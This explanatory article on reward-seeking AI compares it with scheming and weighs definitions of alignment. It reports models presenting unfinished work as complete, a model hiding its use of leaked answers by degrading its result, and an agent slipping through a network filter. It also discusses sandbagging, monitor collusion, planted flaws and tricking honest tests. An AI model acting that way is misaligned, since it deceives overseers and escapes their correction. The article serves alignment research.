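# Approval-seeking and reward-seeking AI that behaves well only while watched

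## What does it mean for an AI to seek approval or reward?

A reward-seeking AI is a system whose final aim is to score well with whatever evaluates it. "Approval-seeking" is the more natural word when the evaluator is a person, or a machine standing in for one, and the score is a favorable opinion. Such a system can do excellent work as long as somebody checks it accurately, because the surest way to score well is then to do what the people in charge want. It will act much like a system that cares about those people. The two systems behave differently when the checking stops or goes wrong, which is why AI safety researchers are interested in the difference.

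If an AI seeks approval or reward, it normally acquired that aim through training rather than from developers writing it in, so readers first need to know something about how training works.

### How a language model gets its marks

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. To turn it into an assistant, they train it to imitate sample answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

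The reward can come from several sources. People can rate answers, but because this is slow, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. For programming tasks, developers can run automatic tests on the code and count the passes. Another language model can also grade the answers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used this last method in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained a small open model from OpenAI on synthetic documents describing five rules of conduct, then on sample answers that followed the rules. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked answers against the rules and set the reward.

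A grader is whatever scores the model, such as a human rater, a reward model, a set of tests or a judge. The term also covers an evaluator who examines a finished model and a monitor that watches it in use. Graders can be crude. In one task that Khursheed and colleagues used to measure cheating, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that its score depends on a count of phrases like "grateful". A note that repeats such phrases scores well whether or not anyone would be glad to receive it.

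The grader is distinct from the principal, the person or organization whose interests the system should serve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published statement of how its Claude models should behave, applies the word "principal" to the companies that build products on Claude and the users who talk to it. It treats serving a principal as more than pleasing one. A user who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. A grader that checks only the one bug will give the same mark whether or not Claude mentions the others. One person can be both principal and grader, like a manager who reviews work she commissioned, but her verdict still may not reflect her interests.

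*Fitness-Seekers* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share one reward, which may not match a single conversation. If developers reward a model for writing code and separately reward it for finding faults in that code, the writing and the fault-finding are two episodes. Work from many conversations can also form a single episode if it all contributes to one reward. The boundary matters because training does not penalize a model for ignoring what happens outside the episode.

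### From sycophants to reward-on-the-episode seekers

The best-known picture of an approval-seeking system comes from Cotra (2021). *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no trusted adult to turn to, and must hire someone to run the company and manage the child's life. The child has no résumés or references and must judge applicants by whatever interview or trial the child can think up. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever keeps the child happy in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

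None of the child's tests can reliably tell the different kinds of applicant apart. If the applicants explain their strategies, the child will pick the one that sounds best to an eight-year-old. If the child hires whoever makes decisions most like the child's own, the company will be run with an eight-year-old's judgment. Even a trial period will favor whoever makes the child happiest or puts the most money in the bank account, and a capable applicant of any kind can do that. In the analogy, the child represents the developer and the hiring process represents training, which relied mainly on outward behavior when Cotra wrote.

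Cotra's idea of sycophancy was a model that pursues human approval literally and single-mindedly, which is broader than the chatbot flattery the word has since come to describe. A financial adviser model that had earned approval for making customers money might put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. A journalism model that had earned approval for attracting readers might invent stories, along with video interviews to support them. People would sometimes find out and lower their ratings of the conduct afterwards. Cotra thought it very unclear whether this would teach the model to correct people's errors for them or only to hide its misconduct, and doubted that anyone could tell which had happened.

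Some researchers find this comparison to job applicants too human. Cotra herself reported the objection that advanced models might turn out to be more like tools, or act largely out of habit, with no long-term goals. This is a serious objection, and answering it requires saying what "wanting" reward means. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long study of whether AI systems will fake good motives to gain power, responds by considering only systems that can usefully be described as using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system wants reward in this sense, whether or not it has feelings, if it chooses actions for their effect on its reward and would choose others if the route to reward changed.

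Carlsmith also gave Cotra's sycophant a more exact form, the "reward-on-the-episode seeker", and explained it by comparing three engineers at a widget company. The first tries to make good widgets. The second tries to get good performance reviews because they bring a raise and eventually a nicer house, so good reviews are an instrumental aim, wanted as a means to something else. The third simply likes getting good reviews, so they are a terminal aim, wanted for their own sake. All three may make identical widgets. The reward-on-the-episode seeker corresponds to the third engineer. An engineer who wanted good reviews as a means to power would roughly correspond to a schemer.

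The words "on the episode" also matter, because a reward-on-the-episode seeker cares only about its reward for the current episode. A system that wanted as much reward as possible over all time would have a reason to gain power now and collect more reward later, and Carlsmith would class it as a schemer if it behaved well in order to gain that power.

The engineer who just tries to make good widgets is like what Carlsmith calls a "training saint", a system that wants the thing its developers reward. If they reward a model for collecting gold coins, a training saint wants gold coins, whereas a reward-seeker wants the reward and collects coins to get it. A training saint is not necessarily one of Cotra's saints, because it wants the wrong thing if the developers picked the wrong thing to reward.

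### What counts as a reward-seeker

The fullest recent definition comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. Under this definition, a model is reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide what it does. This excludes a model that reliably earns high reward but has no concept of a grader, as well as one that reasons at length about how someone will score it but then acts on other values.

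This definition doesn't specify why the model cares about the grader's verdict, so it includes systems that seek approval to protect some other goal. Carlsmith's requirement that the aim be terminal excludes them. A reward-seeker in the strict sense represents its grader, acts on what it believes the grader rewards, and wants the reward for its own sake.

Alex Turner had used a different criterion in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner's "reward optimizer" is an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, as in his example, the reward optimizer takes the reward and leaves the pizza. An agent can pass this test without representing reward internally, but the definition from Højmark and colleagues would exclude such an agent. The definitions probably agree on most clear cases but disagree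 about well-trained agents whose habits happen to track reward closely.

Under any of these definitions, a model trained with reward does not necessarily seek it. Carlsmith notes that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what objectives, if any, the resulting system has, so the claim that a particular model seeks reward needs evidence. A model may also seek reward in one setting but not in another. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, tied to a particular range of tasks.

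Suppose, for example, that a manager asks an AI agent to condense a 200-page safety audit into five pages. She is busy, and she usually checks the first page of a summary line by line and glances at the rest. The pressure valves at one plant failed inspection, but this finding appears deep in the audit, in an appendix full of tables. Working out how serious it is would take real effort, and the result belongs on about page four of the summary.

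A well-meaning agent does the work because the manager would want to know about the valves. A reward-seeker that has noticed she reads only the first page makes that page flawless and fills the other four with something that looks finished. It does this because the valves don't affect its mark, not out of ill will or as part of a long-range plan. If she usually checked page four, the same agent would have tracked down the finding and written it up properly.

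Now suppose another agent was trained on tasks whose graders looked mostly at openings, and it picked up a habit of taking the most care there. It doesn't know that the manager checks anything, but its summary could match the reward-seeker's word for word. Changing the agents' beliefs would tell them apart. If each agent learned that the manager would check only page four this time, the reward-seeker would move its effort to page four, the habitual agent would still polish page one, and the well-meaning agent would carry on as before. Højmark and colleagues built their experiments on this kind of contrast.

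Something like the manager's summary does happen in practice. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described how Claude Opus 4.5 would leave parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then present the job as complete, with long lists of accomplishments and sometimes a row of checkmarks. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where an omission would not be obvious. When asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded it. He suspects, though, that much of it comes from a mix of habits that did well in training, and less from one coherent aim. His account rests mostly on his own use of two Claude models on unusually hard tasks, so it is a poor guide to how common the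 behavior is.

### Reward hacking is something else

Reward hacking is behavior that scores well in a way the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking is a motive, and either can occur without the other.

An AI can hack its reward without thinking about reward. In a well-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, never finishing the race. Højmark and colleagues don't count this as reward-seeking, because the agent had no awareness of a grader or of its own training. Language models can also cheat without thinking about reward. Mallen, of Redwood Research, classifies hard-coding the answer to a faulty test by rote as reward hacking rather than reward-seeking.

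Conversely, a system can be a thorough reward-seeker and never hack. An example is a system that translates contracts and cares only about its score. A bilingual lawyer reads every translation in full and marks it for accuracy. Any shortcut would lower the system's score, so it takes none, and its translations are faithful. The lawyer could read its work for years without learning that it cares only about the score.

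A record of cheating is therefore weaker evidence of reward-seeking than it looks, and a clean record is weak evidence against it. Experienced observers can disagree about what drives the same conduct. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and places Greenblatt's examples among the reflexes. According to the post, Claude Opus easily agrees that the user dislikes a show of success, but it is nearly impossible to get it to stop putting one on. A system trying to satisfy the user, or even a gullible judge, ought to have adjusted. One of Højmark's co-authors objected in the comments that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The writer accepted this and maintained that context determines which behavior appears. The same model could plausibly rely on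 reflexes in everyday work and pursue reward more flexibly when a task looks graded.

### When its conduct departs from the principal's interests

A reward-seeker should serve its principal about as well as an equally capable saint while a grader is present, accurate and beyond the system's control. Højmark and colleagues describe what can go wrong when one of those conditions fails.

If the manager is on leave and nobody will ever look at the summary, a reward-seeker has no reward to seek, and its aim alone does not determine what it will do. It could turn in sloppy work, fall back on old habits, or behave as though somebody were watching. Redwood Research's Mallen regards the question as ambiguous but finds the last outcome quite plausible, since the system may act on the possibility that it is still in training. Developers might also keep training the system while it is in use, in which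 case grading would never entirely stop.

The grader may be mistaken. The manager's reliance on the first page is a mild example, and the Ponzi-scheme adviser in Cotra's essay is a serious one. In both, the system delivers what looks right to the grader instead of what is right. A well-meaning system would accept a lower mark from the same grader or, better, tell someone about the error. This is probably the most common way for a reward-seeker to go wrong, because almost every grader has blind spots, and a more capable system will find more of them.

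A system may also be able to take over the grader, in which case it no longer needs to satisfy it. How it would do this depends on what it cares about, because "reward" can refer to any of several steps. In Carlsmith's account, something records the model's behavior, a person or program evaluates the record, a computer stores the resulting number, and the training algorithm uses the number to change the weights. The results of these steps rise and fall together in ordinary training, so good performance reveals little about which one a system cares about. A system that cares about the record might tamper with the cameras or sensors, while one that cares about the evaluation might manipulate the evaluator. In Mallen's example, a system that cares about the number the algorithm uses would exploit a bug to overwrite it, even if the tests still failed and the logged reward stayed low.

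A reward-seeker can also misjudge what its grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues set such errors aside because any system can misread its target and further training usually reduces the problem. Further training does not help when the grader itself is mistaken, because a system that has read the grader correctly already gets full marks.

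## How does such a system differ from a schemer?

Under accurate oversight, a reward-seeker and a schemer may do equally good work, because both are trying to score well. But a reward-seeker wants a good score for its own sake, while a schemer, as Carlsmith defines it, wants one as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs.

This definition leaves out some systems that want reward as a means to another goal. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants its designers to get raises and scores well because it expects high scores to lead to those raises. This AI isn't a schemer because it isn't seeking power.

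The usual explanation for why good marks would lead to power is that they protect a system's goals. Training alters a system that scores badly, and may change what it wants. Carlsmith compares this to an employee whose brain is hooked up to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make her a better widget engineer. She would rather compose music, and hopes to get free of the machine one day. Until then, she might engineer widgets as well as she can so that the machine changes her less. Carlsmith is unsure that this strategy would work for an AI, since training might keep altering its goals however well it scored. A reward-seeker has no separate goal to protect in this way, because it wants the good marks themselves.

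### How far ahead each one looks

A reward-seeker doesn't care what happens after the episode ends. Suppose no AI could seize control for at least six months, and an episode lasts a week. Carlsmith points out that a reward-seeker would then gain nothing by helping to prepare a takeover, whereas a schemer might start preparing at once. If the reward-seeker learned that other AIs were planning a takeover, and telling the developers would raise its reward, it would tell them.

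He also expects a system with a short horizon to seek fewer resources. A system whose goal is to make between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. can almost fully achieve it without much power, whereas more power is always useful to a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space.

This is less reassuring when episodes are long. Developers want AI systems that can carry out long projects, so they may well train on long episodes, and a system with a year to work could find that seizing control increases its reward before the episode ends. A system's concern about one episode's reward can also extend past the end of that episode. Carlsmith describes a system that cares about the reward for a single episode, and in particular that nobody ever edits the number stored in the database. It would have a reason to guard that database forever. He warns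 that developers could accidentally teach a system this concern if they routinely revised old rewards.

The two systems also differ in when they would sandbag, or do badly on purpose. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers want to know whether a model can hack a particular computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They can't do this themselves, but they can easily see whether the banana is there, so they can give full reward for success. A reward-seeker will try its best, while a schemer might fail deliberately so that the developers underestimate it.

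A reward-seeker's flawed work would also differ in kind from a schemer's. Carlsmith compares the reward-seeker's work to buggy software that an engineer built to impress a naive supervisor. The schemer's might be more like software built to embezzle from the company without the supervisor noticing, though a weak supervisor could miss the problems in either.

These contrasts assume that the schemer takes some risks. If the developers caught it sandbagging or planting a flaw, they could study it and use the case to warn others. A cautious schemer might therefore avoid such acts until it was nearly certain of success, and until then its behavior would look much like a reward-seeker's.

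### Would one copy report another?

AI companies run many copies of a model at once and may use one copy to monitor another. How much they can trust the monitor depends partly on whether the copies share a goal.

If a schemer's goal concerns the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist, all its copies want the same outcome. A copy therefore has a reason to accept a low score, or to keep quiet about another copy's misconduct, if that helps their shared plan. But a reward-seeker wants reward for its own episode, so one copy gains nothing from another's success, just as an employee gains nothing from a colleague's good performance review.

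Redwood Research's Mallen concludes that a reward-seeking monitor would probably report a copy of itself. The monitor gets reward for reporting, and if it covers for the copy, it risks a low score because the case might be a training example. Mallen remarks that a schemer would be much safer if it reported itself whenever it saw itself trying to take over, even if nothing else about it changed. Reward-seekers would probably do this already.

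Reward-seeking monitors may become less reliable at reporting misconduct as these systems become more capable. A monitor earns reward for a report only if the developers can recognize the misconduct once it is pointed out. If an attack is so subtle that careful inspection wouldn't confirm it, the monitor has little incentive to report it. The copy being monitored might also promise the monitor a generous reward after a successful takeover. Mallen notes that keeping such a promise would take very few resources. A monitor that cares only about its immediate reward may not be interested, but copies could collude through this kind of bargain even without a common goal.

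### The honest test

A reward-seeker wants something that developers can give it. Carlsmith argues that developers can use this to get the system to reveal itself, a method he calls an honest test and credits to Holden Karnofsky.

The developers give the model real control, inside a sealed computing environment, over the process that assigns its reward and, in Mallen's version, over its own weights and training. They tell the model truthfully what it controls and give it evidence. Then they watch whether it does its assigned task or sets its reward to the maximum. In a more modest version, the model doesn't control the reward process, but dishonest or harmful conduct in the episode really will earn a high reward, and the developers give the model good evidence of that.

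Carlsmith contrasts an honest test, which involves no deception, with a trap, in which developers fool a model into thinking that it has, say, a chance to escape. A sufficiently capable model may see through the deception.

In theory, a reward-seeker takes the reward. It may understand that the developers will then decide against using it, but it doesn't care about anything that happens after the episode. A schemer has to weigh the offer against its plans. Suppose it values whatever it could do inside the sealed environment at 1, and thinks that staying undetected gives it a 1-in-100 chance of an outcome worth 1,000. Waiting then has an expected value of 10, so it turns the offer down and continues with its task.

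Developers could try to tempt a schemer with something better than reward, such as a large, secure computing cluster to use as it likes. But they don't know what it wants. It may care about something that computing can't produce, and even if it wants the cluster, it may expect to get far more by waiting.

Carlsmith thinks a working test for reward-seeking would help developers in practice. A model identified as a reward-seeker would still be misaligned, but developers would know its goal and which incentives it will respond to.

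The main weakness is that the model has to believe the offer, and an honest test and a good trap may look the same to it. Mallen asks how the model could know that the developers won't interrupt it as soon as it tries to take the reward and train against what it did. A reward-seeker that suspects this will decline precisely because it wants reward. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a model is well-meaning, or that it is a schemer. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to trust them, though Mallen thinks neither is sure to work. Carlsmith adds that trust will be harder to win if the developers have been deceiving the model elsewhere, as they do whenever they set a trap.

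Models already show something like this suspicion. Højmark and colleagues gave models prompts in which the grader's stated preference conflicted with someone else's. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took the conflict for a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, and nobody offered the models control of their reward. Still, the first model's pursuit of reward led it to turn down the answer that seemed likely to be rewarded.

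Training can also spoil the test. Suppose developers penalize a model each time it takes the reward. They may hope to remove its desire for reward, but the model could instead learn that such offers are never genuine. It would then pass every later test while still wanting reward.

A model that takes the reward could still be a schemer, since a schemer might take it if it thought the developers wouldn't be very concerned. Mallen expects that developers with a reward-seeker will probably notice at some point that something is wrong, but they may not be able to tell what kind of misalignment it is. He expects them to notice partly because a reward-seeker may be careless outside tests too. The current episode is its only chance to get what it wants, so if it finds a way to seize the reward in ordinary training, it might not care much about getting caught.

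### Hiding an act and hiding an aim

A reward-seeker can hide its aims, as a schemer does, so hiding them doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Carlsmith borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which a human rater asks an AI whether it wants to help people. The AI could warmly say yes, or it could say that it wants various things, in some sense of "want", and that many of them don't help people. The rater will probably prefer the first answer, so a system seeking a high rating will give it, even if the second is closer to the truth.

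A reward-seeker will misrepresent its aims when the grader rewards that, but it has no lasting reason to keep them secret. If the grader credibly offers a reward for candor, the reward-seeker will be candid. A schemer has a reason to keep up the pretense even when doing so lowers its score, because exposure threatens its plans.

A system can also hide a particular action, whatever its aims. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company shared with a limited group of partners in April 2026. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for its task, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

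Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a similar episode. An earlier version of the model had instructions to stay out of some database records that revealed the answer. While fixing a different bug, it accidentally made a search too broad and found the answer. The model didn't mention this. It submitted the leaked number as its own estimate and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

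Anthropic's researchers also looked at the model's internal activity during the episode. They found nothing worrying when it wrote the search, which suggests that it came across the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features that they associate with cheating became active, and features that they associate with avoiding suspicion were active as it built the interval.

Anthropic saw cover-ups of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing of earlier versions of the model, and found no clear case in the final version. The company is fairly confident that the model was at least loosely trying to complete the user's task, though by unwanted means, and had no unrelated hidden goal.

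Several motives could explain the hidden act. Suppose a perfect answer would score 100 points, but has a 30% chance of prompting a check that reduces the score to zero, so it averages 70. A slightly worse answer that scores 90, with only a 5% chance of prompting a check, averages 85.5. A reward-seeker would spoil its answer to gain the extra 15.5 points. A schemer might do the same to avoid drawing attention to itself. A model with neither aim might be imitating how people behave when they have seen something they shouldn't have.

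Timing could help to distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. If a check could only happen after the grade was final, a reward-seeker would gain nothing by degrading its answer, but a schemer would still have a reason to, because the check could affect its future.

### The wider family of fitness-seekers

A system might come to want reward or something else close to the training process. Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for any system that wants to be selected by that process, or wants something that leads almost directly to being selected. The classic example is the reward-on-the-episode seeker. He also describes systems that care about something smaller than the episode or about what comes after it.

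The smaller unit is a single action. In basic forms of reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens each action in proportion to its "return", which is the sum of the rewards from that point onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose value. If γ is 1, later rewards keep their full value. A return-on-the-action seeker wants the highest return for the action it is taking now.

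Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so the distinction doesn't affect their behavior. With rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and γ at 1, the return at every step is 10, the same as the reward for the episode. The return and the reward for the episode can differ when rewards arrive at several points. For example, in a three-step episode with γ at 0.5, the system might have a choice at the second step between taking a reward of 2 immediately and waiting for a reward of 3 at the end.

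| Choice at step 2 | Rewards | Plain total | Return at step 2 | Return at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 0, 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| Take 2 now | 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

A system that wanted the largest plain total would wait. A return-on-the-action seeker would take the 2. (Strictly, Mallen uses "reward on the episode" only for a single reward at the end, so the plain total is a stand-in for it here.)

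The last column shows that the first action's return would also have been higher if the second action had taken the 2. Actions can have different returns without having conflicting incentives. Mallen thinks real conflicts could come from quirks of the training algorithm. For example, training algorithms commonly limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, which can give actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

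A system that chooses each action only for that action's own reward is even further from a schemer than an ordinary reward-seeker is. It could hardly take over the world in one action, so a takeover would need several actions to work together, and the system wouldn't choose any of them to increase the reward for the others. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because a system that gained control of the reward could then reward the other actions too, while giving up almost nothing.

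### Influence-seekers, and where scheming begins

Mallen's "deployment influence seeker" wants to be the one doing the work once the company deploys its model. It will seek reward when that helps it get selected and give up reward when giving it up helps more.

In an honest test, this system declines the reward, because taking it would lead the developers to remove the system. If it is monitoring a copy of itself, it may not report the copy's misconduct, because a report could lead the company to withdraw the model they both run on. In these two situations, it behaves like a schemer.

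The remaining difference is mostly one of time horizon. An influence-seeker wants to survive the current round of selection or last through its deployment, while a schemer wants influence for the sake of something further off, perhaps decades away. Mallen doubts that this difference would last once an influence-seeker became powerful. A system with total power can never be removed by selection, so taking power would be the surest way for an influence-seeker to get what it wants.

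Being deployed might also change an influence-seeker's priorities. Suppose it passes inspection and goes into use, and the developers stop training it. It then has most of the near-term influence it could hope for. If it also cared slightly about its longer-term influence, that concern could now guide much more of its behavior, because it has little near-term influence left to pursue.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the related worry that a system's fitness-seeking motives may change into more ambitious ones while it is at work. A change in only one copy might be enough, because that copy could pass its new goal to others through shared memory or further training.

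The distinction can blur from the other side too. Mallen suggests that a schemer might forget why it wanted to be selected but keep wanting it, which would make it an influence-seeker. Even a system that had pursued reward throughout training might turn down an offer of high reward the first time accepting would mean being removed. High reward and surviving selection had always gone together until then, and once it has to choose, avoiding removal may seem the more natural thing to want.

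Some influence-seekers could be fairly easy to work with. One that was content to review code alongside other AIs might agree to reveal its aim in return for being allowed to keep doing so. Mallen expects that if developers kept removing the influence-seekers they noticed, they would eventually risk selecting for ones that wanted the most important and safety-critical work.

### Why one act cannot settle the matter

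In the earlier example, a manager asked an AI agent to summarize a safety audit. If she is checking page four, a well-meaning agent and a reward-seeker would both write up the failed valves properly. A schemer would too, to earn her trust or to avoid retraining.

Changing the page a grader checks would expose an agent that was following the grader's marks, but it wouldn't show why the agent wanted them. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both terminal and instrumental forms, and they point out that the two look the same under oversight.

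To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change what the grade leads to. Suppose the manager truthfully tells the agent that she will grade this summary but nobody will ever use the grade, and that the company will retire the agent tonight regardless. A terminal reward-seeker still has a reason to do well, because it wants the grade itself. As Højmark and colleagues note, an instrumental one has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect anything it cares about. But a schemer might doubt the story and keep working hard just in case, so a good summary wouldn't rule out scheming.

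There may be no clear line between a system that seeks approval for its own sake and a schemer that seeks it as a means to something else. An engineer who at first wants good reviews so she can buy a nicer house could, after enough years, care about the reviews and rarely think about the house. There would be no particular moment when her aim stopped being instrumental. An AI system could drift in the same way, and in either direction.

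A system could also seek both reward and long-term power. Imagine one that gives 95% of its concern to reward on the current episode and 5% to gaining power over the long term. In an honest test, the large, immediate reward easily outweighs its interest in power, so the system looks like a pure reward-seeker. Later, while writing code, it sees a chance to leave a flaw that might be useful to it in a few years and that nobody is likely to find before then. Its reward is the same either way, so its small interest in power is enough to make it plant the flaw. Mallen expects a slightly ambitious reward-seeker to be about as noticeable in an honest test as a pure one. But he thinks even this much ambition could plausibly lead it to undermine its developers substantially, because it may find chances to do so while giving up almost no reward.

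## Does it count as aligned?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward-seeker that does good work under oversight is aligned, partly because they define the word differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that a common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behavior. Most current research deals only with behavior, because scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Much of the field therefore uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

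A reward-seeker with an accurate grader behaves as intended. Whether it counts as aligned depends on which situations the definition of alignment covers, and on whether the system's reasons matter as well as its behavior.

### Four definitions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. Suppose a designer builds a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudges a stock. The designer didn't intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the intended objective, so its behavior isn't misaligned. Misaligned behavior is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation.

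A system is *practically aligned* if it doesn't engage in misaligned behavior on any input it will actually receive. It is *fully aligned* if it wouldn't do so on any physically possible input, whether or not it is being watched. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt. Rewriting the system's weights doesn't count as an input, so a system can be fully aligned even if rewriting its weights would make it misaligned.

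*Intent alignment* comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. An AI that simply liked buying oranges would bring H the right fruit without being intent aligned, and would keep buying oranges after H got tired of them. Christiano added on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want.

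The last definition, from moral philosophy, is good conduct *for the right reason*. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) holds that a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she did it "for the relevant moral reasons, that is, the reasons making it right". Kant's shopkeeper is the standard example of someone who does the right thing without meeting this condition. He charges fair prices because this increases his profits, but the profits aren't what makes it right to charge them.

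Arpaly was defining praiseworthiness, but researchers now make a similar distinction for AI. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. May's university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says the paper describes competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

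### Verdicts on five cases

The table applies these definitions to an AI that seeks approval or reward for its own sake. In the first four cases, the AI wants a high mark from its grader. In the fifth, it wants the approval its principal would give after careful thought.

| Case | Practically aligned? | Fully aligned? | Intent aligned? | Right reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader is always present and right | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
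| The AI wrongly believes it is always watched | Yes, while the belief lasts | Probably not | No | No |
| Grading stops, and the AI knows | Depends on what it does next | Probably not | No | No |
| The grader is fooled | No | No | No | No |
| The AI seeks its principal's considered judgment | Yes, if it predicts that judgment well | Only if nothing could distort the judgment | Yes, or nearly | Disputed |

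In the first four rows, only the verdict on practical alignment changes much. If grading stops in February, the same reward-seeker can be practically aligned in January but not in March. The other verdicts are about what the system is like, which hasn't changed.

Full alignment is doubtful even when the grader is permanent and perfect, because somebody could still send the system a forged message announcing that grading had ended. If the system would believe the message and then do careless work, it fails the definition, even if nobody ever sends one. The table's entry is "probably not" because the system might instead carry on as before.

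All the definitions count an AI as misaligned if it fools the grader by aiming for the appearance of success. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simple system trained from human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as though it was holding the ball, and the human supervisors gave it high marks. That system may not have been aware that anyone was grading it, but a reward-seeker would do the same sort of thing because it had noticed where the camera was.

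Suppose instead that the agent summarizing the safety audit for its manager misreads a table and sincerely reports that the valves passed inspection, and the grader doesn't notice. Carlsmith wouldn't call this misaligned behavior, because nothing is wrong with the agent's objective. So even practical alignment doesn't depend only on behavior. An observer has to know why the summary omits the valve failure before deciding whether the omission counts against the agent. At the time, Carlsmith had no rigorous account of how to determine this, and suggested that people could if necessary stop using the word "alignment" and talk only about unintended behavior.

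Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines an agent as "impact aligned" if it doesn't take actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. This definition does leave out motives, so a reward-seeker under perfect oversight could meet it, and the sincere agent that misread the table could fail it.

The table counts a system as intent aligned only if doing what its principal wants is more than a means to something else. This is why the first row has a "no" under intent alignment, even though a reward-seeker with an accurate grader works out what its principal wants and then does it. Christiano's wording also allows a "yes", because such a system is in a sense trying to do what its principal wants, as a contractor who works only for the money tries to do what the client wants. But that reading would make a schemer intent aligned for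 as long as it was earning its developers' trust, and the term would then be of little use.

### If the oversight never lapsed

Suppose two agents write summaries for the manager throughout her career. One cares about her interests and the other cares only about its mark. A checker compares every page of every summary with the original audit, never makes a mistake, and can't be bribed, misled or switched off. Both agents write up the valves properly every time. The manager gets the same summaries from each, and the workers at the plant are equally safe. Nobody who deals with the agents would have a reason to prefer one to the other, so it seems odd to call only one aligned.

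Carlsmith expresses some sympathy with this view in his 2022 report. He calls full alignment very desirable for safety, but adds that "it's practical alignment that we care about" in the end. He also points out that much of human society works this way. An employer who hires a contractor doesn't need him to care about the company. She pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. Similarly, a robot that cleans houses doesn't need to share its owner's political views.

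Someone who takes this position can still think that motives matter. Arpaly notes that one can consistently hold that an action's desirability depends entirely on its consequences, while its moral worth depends partly on its motive. A shopkeeper's desire for profit doesn't harm a customer who pays a fair price. Similarly, a reward-seeker might deserve no credit for its work and still be all that its principal needs.

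The most common reply is that real oversight is nothing like this. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) argues that the most advanced AI systems already work too fast, and at too great a scale and complexity, for people to supervise them in real time. It describes a 2026 case in which an agent training inside a sealed, monitored environment reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filter. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but nobody stopped the run until two and a half hours later. A later review found similar cases that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were.

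This shows that the argument's premise is rarely true, but it doesn't refute the argument. If oversight lapses and the system misbehaves, the system isn't practically aligned either. A defender of the behavioral view can accept every example of failed oversight and say that the definition classified each system correctly.

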